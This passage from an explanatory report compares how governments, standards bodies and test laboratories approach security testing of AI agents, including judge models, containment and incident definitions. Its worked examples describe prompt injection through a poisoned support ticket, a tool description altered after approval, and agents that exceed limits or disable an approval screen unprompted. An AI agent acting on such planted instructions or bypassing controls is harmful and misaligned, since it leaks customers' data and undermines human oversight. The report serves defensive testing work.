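To find those error rates, people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including runs it considered safe. The sample should come from the same kind of test, since the Farsi results show how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the task. The correction becomes unreliable when the true rate is very low, because a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can be larger than the true rate.

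An attack can also fool the model that judges it. Nasr and colleagues warn that an automated search for successful attacks may find text that does this without causing the intended harm, and they checked their own successes by hand. The competition's organisers removed the attacker's text from the judging model's input. They also used ordinary software to check the agent's actions in 39 of 41 scenarios, and needed the model mainly to assess the final reply. The model's pass mark of 7 out of 10 came from earlier competitions, and the organisers had not tested it on the new data.

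For the poisoned ticket, a tester can avoid most of this trouble by checking whether marked records arrive at the outside address. A model judge is more useful for questions that software can't easily answer, such as whether the agent's summary would mislead the employee. A report that relies on a model judge should give the judge's version, instructions, pass mark and rate of agreement with people on that test.

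## What governments and standards bodies ask of agent testing

Official guidance tells organisations to test their AI agents but leaves most of the test design to them. None of the texts in this section requires anyone to run a particular test. Since the summer of 2026, much of the new material has dealt with containing agents during a test rather than making the results repeatable.

### The Five Eyes guidance

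The guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partners that the first section drew on is called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published it on 1 May 2026, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). For agents still in development, the agencies recommend that testers:

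- take their scenarios from a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how, and include edge cases;
- draw out the full range of the agent's behaviour, for example by taking several responses to the same prompt and selecting the best;
- test the agent at different levels of autonomy, and with different tools, models and access to resources;
- vary the timing of the test and whether other agents are present;
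- red-team the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), possibly with several agents at once or with chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking parts of the system.

Once an agent is in use, the agencies recommend regular penetration tests and red team exercises aimed at agentic behaviour. They also want operators to check regularly whether the agent can get around its guardrails, monitors, input filters and human approvals.

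This is good advice on what to vary, but the agencies don't say how many combinations to test. If a tester chose two settings each for autonomy, tools, model, access, timing and other agents, there would be 64 combinations. Testing each one ten times would take 640 runs for a single poisoned ticket. Most testers would have to pick a few combinations, and two laboratories could easily pick different ones. The agencies also don't set a number of runs, a pass mark or an interval between tests.

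Some of the advice under the heading "Comprehensive testing" is about training. Developers are supposed to expose the model to examples of abuse so that it learns to recognise them. Testers should not reuse those examples, because the model has already been trained on them. For the same reason, GPT-Red is a poor test of the models OpenAI trains on its attacks.

One of the guidance's examples of risk could fairly easily become a repeatable test. In it, an agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on permission checks made at startup. A tester could imitate this by withdrawing the agent's access to billing records halfway through a session and then asking it for one. Two testers would probably agree on the result, because the agent either gets the record or does not.

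The agencies warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in meaning, vary by scenario and capture real conditions only partly. They say these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They therefore recommend more research, realistic benchmark data and shared findings, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Using a support agent that can read every customer's record arguably goes against this advice, however well the agent does in a test.

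Later statements from the same countries have not added a test procedure. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), of which the ACSC is part, repeated the call for red teaming and adversarial testing (ASD, 2026). On 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice that concentrates on containing agents in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance is still in development.

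### Singapore's addendum

*Securing Agentic AI*, dated 17 June 2026, is an addendum on agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), which is unrelated to the Cloud Security Alliance. It supplements two documents from 2024. The first sets out security principles for the whole life of an AI system, and the second lists practical measures that system owners "may consider".

CSA released the addendum for public consultation, and it is not binding. CSA presents it as help for owners in securing their agents, not as a common test for laboratories. No revised version appears to have been published since June.

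### Finland's testing chapter

*Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026) goes into more detail, with a whole chapter on testing. Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, produced it with the country's National Emergency Supply Agency and the company Solita. The chapter relies on OWASP's AI Testing Guide and divides test cases among four layers. They include direct and indirect prompt injection at the application layer, poisoning at the model layer, supply-chain tampering at the infrastructure layer, and exposed training data at the data layer.

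The chapter treats one-off acceptance testing as insufficient because models, tools and data keep changing. The table lists the main kinds of test the chapter recommends.

| Test | What Traficom recommends | What the tester still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Combine automated tests with expert review; a separate model may judge the agent's answers | The judge, its criteria and how often a person checks it |
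| Adversarial | Try to break the agent and bypass its guardrails, including with input that looks harmless | The attacks and the number of attempts |
| Stress | Observe how the agent handles errors and unpredictable situations, such as conflicting sources | The faults to introduce and the acceptable response |
| Simulation | Simulate realistic conversations and conditions, then try the agent in a small deployment | The scenarios and the size of the deployment |
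| Regression | Rerun automated tests on a regular schedule, especially when the model changes | The schedule and the size of change that matters |

Traficom recognises that an agent may have no single correct answer, and tells testers to allow for a range of acceptable outputs. It also tells them to compare several rounds of testing, but does not say how many. This omission matters most for regression tests, which are supposed to reveal even minor deviations. Suppose the support agent leaks on 10% of poisoned tickets before a model update and on 20% afterwards. With 50 independent runs on each version, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect the change less than a third of the time. The tester would need about 200 runs on each version to detect it 80% of the time.

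The chapter refers readers to OWASP's online documents for the test cases, and those documents can change. A laboratory that reports following Traficom's guidance would therefore not identify the attacks unless it also named the OWASP test cases and their version.

Traficom's appendix lists open-source tools for each type of attack. The five for prompt injection include PyRIT and Garak, which scans language models for vulnerabilities. The appendix lists all five as supporting text, but none as supporting images, audio or video. A tester who used only these tools could miss instructions hidden in a screenshot that a customer attaches to a ticket.

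The threat modelling template helps testers decide what to test first by combining four levels of likelihood with four levels of impact. Suppose an assessor rates the poisoned ticket's impact as "significant" and its likelihood as "possible", because such an attack has already happened somewhere. The risk is then "significant", and the company should reduce it quickly. If a second assessor calls the attack "almost certain", because an attacker can keep opening tickets, the risk becomes "intolerable" and the company should act immediately. The template doesn't link either level of likelihood to a measured success rate.

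In its checklist for buyers, Traficom suggests asking whether a supplier allows time to test a new model before the old one becomes obsolete, and whether the customer can go back to an earlier model. A company with both options could repeat a test by running the same tickets on the two versions side by side. The checklist and the testing chapter are advice, but Traficom also tells organisations to check whether the EU AI Act, which is law, requires their system to be tested.

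### NIST's agent programme

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative does not appear to have published a procedure for testing the security of agents. CAISI's hijacking experiment, described in the previous section, produced practical advice but not a standard test. NIST's newer publications cover controls, identity, terminology and incidents.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI agent" in a NIST document is an ordinary AI agent. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

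NIST plans control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Once finished, they would be closer to audit checklists than to tests. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. As of 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases. The October update announced the project's new name but no draft for agents.

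Work on agent identity has advanced further. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's approach on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the tenets give each agent its own accountable identity, keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and record its actions in a log it cannot alter. More than 600 responses to an earlier concept paper influenced the tenets.

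A tester could turn some of these tenets into tests, for example by giving the agent a reason to delete a log entry and checking whether it can. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, so a failure might be due to the available tools rather than a mistake by the company. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide, which could give more of the detail testers need.

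NIST has also updated the taxonomy of attacks mentioned in the first section. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft dated 9 November, offers a common language that NIST wants later standards and practice guides to draw on. Two laboratories could use its terms to describe their attackers in the same way but would still need to agree on how many attempts each attacker gets.

One NIST programme addresses the problem of products tuned to a published test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a testbed, launched in July, that evaluates models' performance on data the organisers withhold. Testers could keep poisoned tickets secret in the same way when testing agents, but the programme as described measures performance, not resistance to attack.

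### ISO/IEC standards and accredited testers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards that companies can adopt voluntarily or write into contracts. Traficom points readers to one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Checking compliance with it is closer to an audit than to attacking an agent.

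The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals more directly with testing AI, and its planned parts include one on red teaming. We found no published text of that part, and no draft since the summer that contains a security test specific to agents. For now, a laboratory cannot cite an ISO/IEC red teaming standard instead of describing its own method.

CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, takes a different approach by assessing the tester. Its new standard sets requirements that can be independently assessed for companies that test generative AI and systems built on LLMs, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Accreditation may help a buyer avoid an incompetent tester, but it does not by itself make two companies' results comparable.

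### Keeping the test contained

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how AI agents under evaluation in 2026 reached real systems outside their test environments. A test can therefore harm people who never agreed to take part.

In Australia, ASD's ACSC published guidance on this problem, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November. It is for organisations that assess the hacking abilities of models and agents, or that plan to use them in cyber defence. It focuses on higher-risk tests, where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where the tester has weakened the model's safeguards. The guidance may not cover a test of an ordinary support agent, but the same precautions make sense whenever the agent has working tools.

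The centre recommends that testers first threat-model the test itself, working out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For the support agent, a tester might notice that the email tool can send to any address, although the test needs only one.

Testers should then limit the agent's permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. If a password works for one hour and opens only the invented customer database, a copy of it will be of little use the next day. The centre also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. For example, an instruction not to email outsiders is weak protection in a test of whether the agent ignores its instructions.

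The third precaution is to test the emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the run. A written procedure may be too slow. If it takes five minutes to find the engineer with the password, an agent that calls a tool every two seconds will make 150 calls in that time. A rehearsal would reveal this delay before the real test. After the real test, testers should fix any vulnerabilities and use what they learned to improve the next one.

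The guidance defines the test harness as all the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure that testers use to manage, constrain, observe and evaluate an agent. Earlier in the year, ASD used "AI model harness" to mean the part of the agent that surrounds the model and handles planning and tool calls. Anyone who reports a "harness failure" should say which kind of harness they mean.

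Containment can also change the test's result. If the harness blocks all outgoing email, the attack in the poisoned ticket will fail even if the security product does nothing, and a careless tester might credit the product. AMTSO's rule avoids this. It says that services that look external should run on infrastructure the tester controls or has isolated, so the email can be delivered without leaving the test environment. Anyone repeating the test also needs to know what the harness blocked, when credentials expired and whether anybody stopped a run early.

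### Control incidents and successful attacks

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October, is a set of voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

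An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. They apply the same reasoning to a model with a deliberate backdoor. The table applies these definitions to the support agent.

| Event | In a test of prompt injection | Under the October definitions |
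|---|---|---|
| A poisoned ticket gets the agent to email customer records to an outsider | Successful attack | Not a control incident, because the attacker instructed the agent |
| Without any planted instructions, the agent breaks the operator's rules and emails the records to an outsider to finish its task | Not a successful attack | Control incident, if the action is significant |
| The agent tries to do the same, but an expired password stops it | Not a successful attack | Probably a near-miss |

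National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sums up the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This is worth asking separately because the company may need different repairs for leaks with and without an attacker. A leak caused by a poisoned ticket shows that the agent trusts the wrong text, while a leak without an attacker shows that it may exceed its limits in normal use.

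Some events will be harder to classify. Suppose an attacker uses a ticket to tell the agent to fetch one customer's record, and the agent switches off the approval screen on its own to get it. An investigator would need the agent's full record of tool calls, and perhaps a run without the ticket, to judge which part was uninstructed.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. He also objects that the practices mainly address the organisations that train or test agents, although outsiders can also be harmed. His company has a commercial interest in incident response, but his point about the definition is sound, because a laboratory could record 200 successful prompt injections and truthfully report no control incidents.

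### Who should hear about an incident

The last three of the ten practices concern reporting. A testing organisation should:

- coordinate with the parties an incident affects;
- notify the government, by meeting any legal duty to report cyber security incidents to CISA, the US cyber security agency, and by voluntarily sharing information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center;
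- share details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The practices create no new duty to do any of this, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that they tell organisations to meet existing legal requirements. Those requirements still apply despite the exclusion of prompt injection. If a poisoned ticket exposed real customer records, the leak could still be a cyber security incident under the existing US definition, which covers harm to the confidentiality of information. If an authorised test leaked invented records to the tester's own address, that would normally be just a test result.

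"As early as feasible" gives the organisation much discretion over when to report. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. A fixed deadline would be easier to check, though early reports might contain more mistakes.

Reporting promptly also depends on good records. SC Media's commentary gives the hypothetical example of a tester that discovers, three months after a test, that its harness was configured incorrectly. The tester should be able to tell each client whether the fault affected that client's runs, which requires a record of the version and configuration used for each run, who approved them and what changed. A second laboratory would need much of the same information to repeat the test.

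NIST plans to revise its main incident guide and examine which logs and evidence investigators need from AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The revised guide may have two parts, one for cyber security incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A leak caused by a poisoned ticket would probably belong in the first part, and an agent that exceeded its limits without an attacker in the second.

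## Terms, attack classes and reporting duties compared

A company might hire a red team that labels its findings with OWASP's list, then choose a security product from a test based on AMTSO's guidelines. To use both sets of results together, the company has to know whether different labels refer to the same attack and whether a word such as "detection" means the same thing in both.

### One attack in five schemes

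In the earlier translation tool example, the publisher changes the tool's description after the company approves the tool, and the support agent then sends full customer records to the publisher's server. A tester could name this attack after its route (the tool supply chain), its flaw (nothing checks whether an approved tool has changed) or its harm (customer records reach an outsider).

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. ATLAS follows the method of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and arranges attacks in a matrix of tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways to achieve them). In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) criticise ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. This can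 leave gaps, but it also means that the entries are based on evidence.

Cisco's own framework contains 19 objectives (what the attacker wants), 40 techniques (how the attacker pursues it) and 112 subtechniques (variants of the techniques). Separate lists cover 14 threats to MCP and 22 to the AI supply chain. Chang and colleagues do not list a further level, procedures (the exact steps and tools of each attack), because these change too quickly. A tester can therefore use the framework to label an attack but still has to write the attack.

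The table shows how a tester might classify the changed translation tool.

| Scheme | Likely labels | What the labels name |
|---|---|---|
| AMTSO's draft | Tool, skill, extension and MCP supply chain; outbound action and data exfiltration | The route; the harm |
| Cloud Security Alliance's guide | Supply chain and dependency attacks; goal and instruction manipulation | The route; what the attacker does to the agent |
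| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04); perhaps tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | The flaw; what the agent does wrong |
| MITRE ATLAS | A supply chain technique; an exfiltration technique | The route; the harm |
| Cisco's framework | Dependency replacement or "rug pull" (9.3.3); tool poisoning (12.1.2); data exfiltration via agent tooling (8.2.3) | The route; what the attacker does to the tool; the harm |

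Some of these labels are debatable. OWASP's ASI02 covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool destructively, and assessors could disagree about whether the translation tool is still legitimate after the change. If the new description instead told the agent to send the records with the company's own email tool, the route and the harm would be much the same, but ASI02 would clearly fit. The authorization category in the Cloud Security Alliance's guide might then fit too, since it includes a test of whether one MCP server can change how an agent uses another (Huang, 2025).

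Cisco's objectives are meant to describe the attacker's goals, but they include both "supply chain compromise" and "data privacy violations". In this attack, the supply chain is only the way to get the data. The numbering also differs between the main text of Cisco's report and its appendix. Technique 1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix, and objective 2 changes from data theft to jailbreak. Testers who record only the numbers could therefore group quite different attacks together. Cisco keeps a current version of the list online, so testers should record the label's name and the date of the version they used along with the number.

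### What a count of findings can hide

Suppose the red team finds that the changed tool and the poisoned ticket each leak customer records. If the team groups its findings by harm, the company sees two cases of data exposure and might stop both with a control on outgoing data. Grouping them by route gives one supply chain attack and one indirect prompt injection. This shows the company that checking approved tools for changes would not stop the ticket attack, but it may overlook the control that could stop both.

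Adding up findings from different schemes can be more misleading. The changed tool alone has 11 possible labels in the table. If one supplier reports 12 supply chain findings and another reports 12 cases of data exfiltration, the company could have from 12 to 24 separate problems. It would have to compare the attack descriptions to find out how many.

A company can avoid double counting by giving each attack one identifier, recording its route, flaw and harm in separate fields, and counting attacks instead of labels. AMTSO's six dimensions come fairly close to this because they separate the attack vector from the type of harm, but they have no field for the flaw, which the company needs to repair.

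### Published mappings and who checked them

Several organisations have published mappings between schemes. The largest described here is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, NIST and ISO documents, and the EU AI Act. OWASP (2026) presents it as a way to connect its guidance with the security and compliance frameworks organisations already use.

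Checking the crosswalk would take 1,275 judgements to compare 51 vulnerabilities with 25 frameworks, even if each framework had only one relevant control. A correct link shows only that a control is relevant to a risk. For example, if the crosswalk links the changed tool to a rule about approving suppliers, the company still has to test whether following that rule would have stopped the leak.

HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, classifies individual findings under OWASP's lists for LLM applications and agents, according to *Advancing AI Red Teaming* by Gautam, who works there. Its software then automatically links accepted findings to other frameworks, including NIST's risk management framework and MITRE ATLAS. Engineers and compliance staff can work from the same finding without maintaining a spreadsheet of links. Gautam cautions that these mappings do not certify or guarantee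 compliance.

Automatic links make reports consistent, but they also repeat mistakes. If HackerOne's software links ASI04 to the wrong control, every finding with that tag will have the same error. A person who maps each finding by hand will probably be less consistent but may notice that a link makes no sense.

SecureIQLab says it has mapped its 32 test scenarios to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's LLM Top 10. The LLM Top 10 is a different list from OWASP's agentic Top 10, so buyers should be careful with a product advertised only as "tested against the OWASP Top 10". A product with a perfect result in SecureIQLab's test might not have been tested with a tool that changed after approval.

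Each organisation made its own mapping, and no independent check of any of them has been found. As a simple check, two people could map the same 50 findings independently and count how often they chose the same labels. Cisco also compared its framework with others on seven dimensions. It rated its own framework "Yes" on all seven and ATLAS "No" on four, including the one for multi-agent systems and tools. Cisco chose the dimensions and sells security products. ATLAS may have changed since the comparison in December 2025.

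Mappings also become outdated. HackerOne and SecureIQLab used the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10, and OWASP has since published a 2026 edition. Gautam gives August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. A mapping should therefore state the edition or date of each framework it covers.

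### Five words with shifting meanings

AMTSO defines an agentic system as one in which an AI model can plan, use tools, retrieve data or otherwise act on someone's behalf. Huang describes agents as designed to operate autonomously for extended periods, and Chang and colleagues emphasise limited human oversight. A support assistant that acts only when an employee asks, and needs approval for every email, is an agent under AMTSO's definition but fits the other two descriptions less well. A company that claims to have tested all its agents may therefore not have tested this assistant.

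Attack success can also mean different things. AMTSO's outcome "missed or successful attack" excludes any attack the product detected, even if the records left the company. Huang suggests reporting successful exploits as a percentage of all attempts, without this exclusion. In the invented test of 400 runs from the section on scoring, the product missed 50 attacks and detected another 40 without stopping them. The attack success rate is 12.5% if a tester uses only AMTSO's outcome, but 22.5% if the tester counts every leak.

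AMTSO's definition of detection can include a log entry that nobody reads. Huang is more interested in whether the people supervising the agent find out in time, and his guide includes tests that suppress or delay alerts. A product could therefore detect every changed tool by AMTSO's definition even if the security team learned of the resulting leaks a week later.

Severity ratings apply to different things. AMTSO asks testers to rate each test case, OWASP's AIVSS scores a flaw in a particular agent, and Cisco assigns severity levels to types of threat to MCP. A malicious tool might be a critical threat in general but a low-severity test case if the tool can read only customers' preferred languages. A reader who sees "critical" in a report needs to know which of these the tester rated.

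Definitions of "incident" differ, which complicates a company's decision about what to report. Under the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, the leak through the translation tool is not a "control incident", because the agent followed an attacker's instructions. In Cisco's framework, Chang and colleagues use "incident" more broadly and propose classifying incidents by the attacker's objective and technique. The company could therefore record the leak as an incident under Cisco's framework and truthfully report no control incidents to the US government. It might still have a legal duty to report the loss of real customer records.

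### The seven points compared

The table applies the seven-point checklist from the first section to five frameworks and the two laboratory methodologies. "Fixed" means the text gives an answer or a rule that a second tester could follow. "Left to the tester" means the text raises the point but leaves the choice open, and "absent" means the text does not address it.

| Framework | Object tested | Attack set | Environment and versions | Attacker's knowledge and effort | Definition of success | Runs and variation | Report |
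|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMTSO's draft | Fixed | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Absent | Fixed | Left to the tester | Fixed |
| Cloud Security Alliance's guide | Fixed | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Absent | Left to the tester |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Fixed | Left to the tester | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
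| MITRE ATLAS | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cisco's framework | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SecureIQLab | Fixed | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Fixed | Left to the tester | Fixed |
| NSS Labs | Fixed | Left to the tester | Absent | Left to the tester | Absent | Absent | Left to the tester |

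The row for NSS Labs covers its announcements and summary, and its full methodology may specify more. The OWASP row covers only the list of risks. OWASP's *Resources Library* also includes a red teaming manual that may fill some of the gaps. Its eight phases include planning, reconnaissance, exploitation and impact assessment. The catalogues from OWASP, MITRE and Cisco have many "absent" cells, which limit their use as test methods but are not faults, because the catalogues are meant to classify attacks.

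Only 9 of the 49 cells read "fixed", all in the columns for the object, the definition of success and the report. None of the seven texts fixes the attack set, the environment, the attacker's effort or the number of runs, so combining the texts would still leave those four points open.

The most important cell is probably AMTSO's attack set, because AMTSO wrote its draft guidelines for laboratories that compare products. The draft lists the changed tool as a kind of attack but does not include the tool, its original description or the new one. One laboratory might write a crude description with an open request for every customer record, while another might disguise the request as a requirement for better translations. A product could block the first attack and miss the second, although both laboratories had followed the draft.

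AMTSO's draft does not tell a laboratory how much its attacker should know. This omission is almost as important, because experiments by Nasr and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence.

AMTSO's definition of success is labelled "fixed" because testers can classify most runs using the six outcomes, although the draft doesn't specify how to turn those outcomes into a score.

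The table entry for SecureIQLab's report is generous because it is based only on which reports the laboratory will publish. Someone repeating the test would also need to know the model's version and the number of runs.

### Where the guidance agrees

AMTSO and the Cloud Security Alliance both want testers to examine whole workflows as well as individual steps. The translation tool's description, for example, was harmless when the company approved it, so a test of the approval step alone would find nothing wrong. A tester has to change the description after approval, give the agent a normal task and check where the records go.

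All five frameworks and both laboratories cover manipulated instructions or the misuse of tools, but to very different depths. AMTSO recommends checking whether a product inspects tool descriptions, changes in capability and outgoing traffic. Huang suggests replacing a trusted component with a malicious version to see whether the agent's scanning tools detect it, and checking whether the agent verifies plugins cryptographically. SecureIQLab has one scenario on unsafe plugin use.

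The documents differ more on recording versions. AMTSO asks for the versions of the product, the agent host and, where available, the model. Chang and colleagues support recording where a model came from and which components it depends on. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide does not tell testers to record the model's version.

Huang recommends red teaming both before and after release, government guidance is to test regularly, and Cisco plans to add continuous automated tests to its framework. But Gautam reports that fewer than half of security teams continuously test for prompt injection. The figure appears to come from HackerOne's survey of 303 security leaders at companies with revenue of at least $250 million, so it is weak evidence about smaller companies. HackerOne also benefits if more companies decide they need such tests.

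### Where it differs

The biggest difference is whether a tester evaluates the agent or the product that protects it. Suppose the model detects the changed description and refuses to send the customer's record. A red team testing the agent could reasonably report that the agent resisted the attack. A laboratory following AMTSO's draft would not credit the product unless the product caused the refusal. SecureIQLab's testers would have no category for the run.

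If a product blocks an attack without logging it, AMTSO would count the attack as prevented, while SecureIQLab would give the product 75%. A red team using the Cloud Security Alliance's guide might report the missing log as a weakness, because one of the guide's categories tests whether investigators can trace what an agent did. A customer whose records stayed safe has little reason to care about the log, but the security team needs it to find and remove the malicious tool.

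Testers also differ in how much they decide in advance. SecureIQLab gives every product the same 32 scenarios, while Huang lets red teamers write their own attacks. Red teamers with that freedom are more likely to discover a flaw such as nobody checking approved tools for changes, but a fixed test is more useful for checking whether the flaw has been repaired.

### Who receives the report

AMTSO expects readers outside the laboratory to use its members' reports, so it asks for enough detail for them to understand what the laboratory tested and where the results may not apply. SecureIQLab and NSS Labs plan to publish their results. Red team reports usually go to the organisation that owns the agent. Huang's guide calls for a detailed report on each test and a summary for stakeholders, and mentions compliance teams as possible recipients. HackerOne adds its framework labels partly because boards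 and regulators want structured evidence about AI risks.

None of these documents creates a legal duty to publish a test result. A laboratory that says it follows AMTSO's guidelines has chosen to accept their reporting requirements, and a red team's duties depend mainly on its contract.

A second tester may be unable to rebuild the attack from a public report, which may omit the malicious tool description, or from a private one, which is available only to the client.

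Chang and colleagues propose a way to share some of the missing material. Security teams already exchange threat information in a machine-readable format called STIX, sent through a system called TAXII. Cisco suggests adding its framework's labels to STIX so that organisations can use the same format for attacks on AI. The company could then warn others about the translation tool without publishing its whole red team report. However, the warning would also have to include the tool's old and new descriptions for another tester to rebuild the attack, and Cisco's framework leaves out that level of detail.
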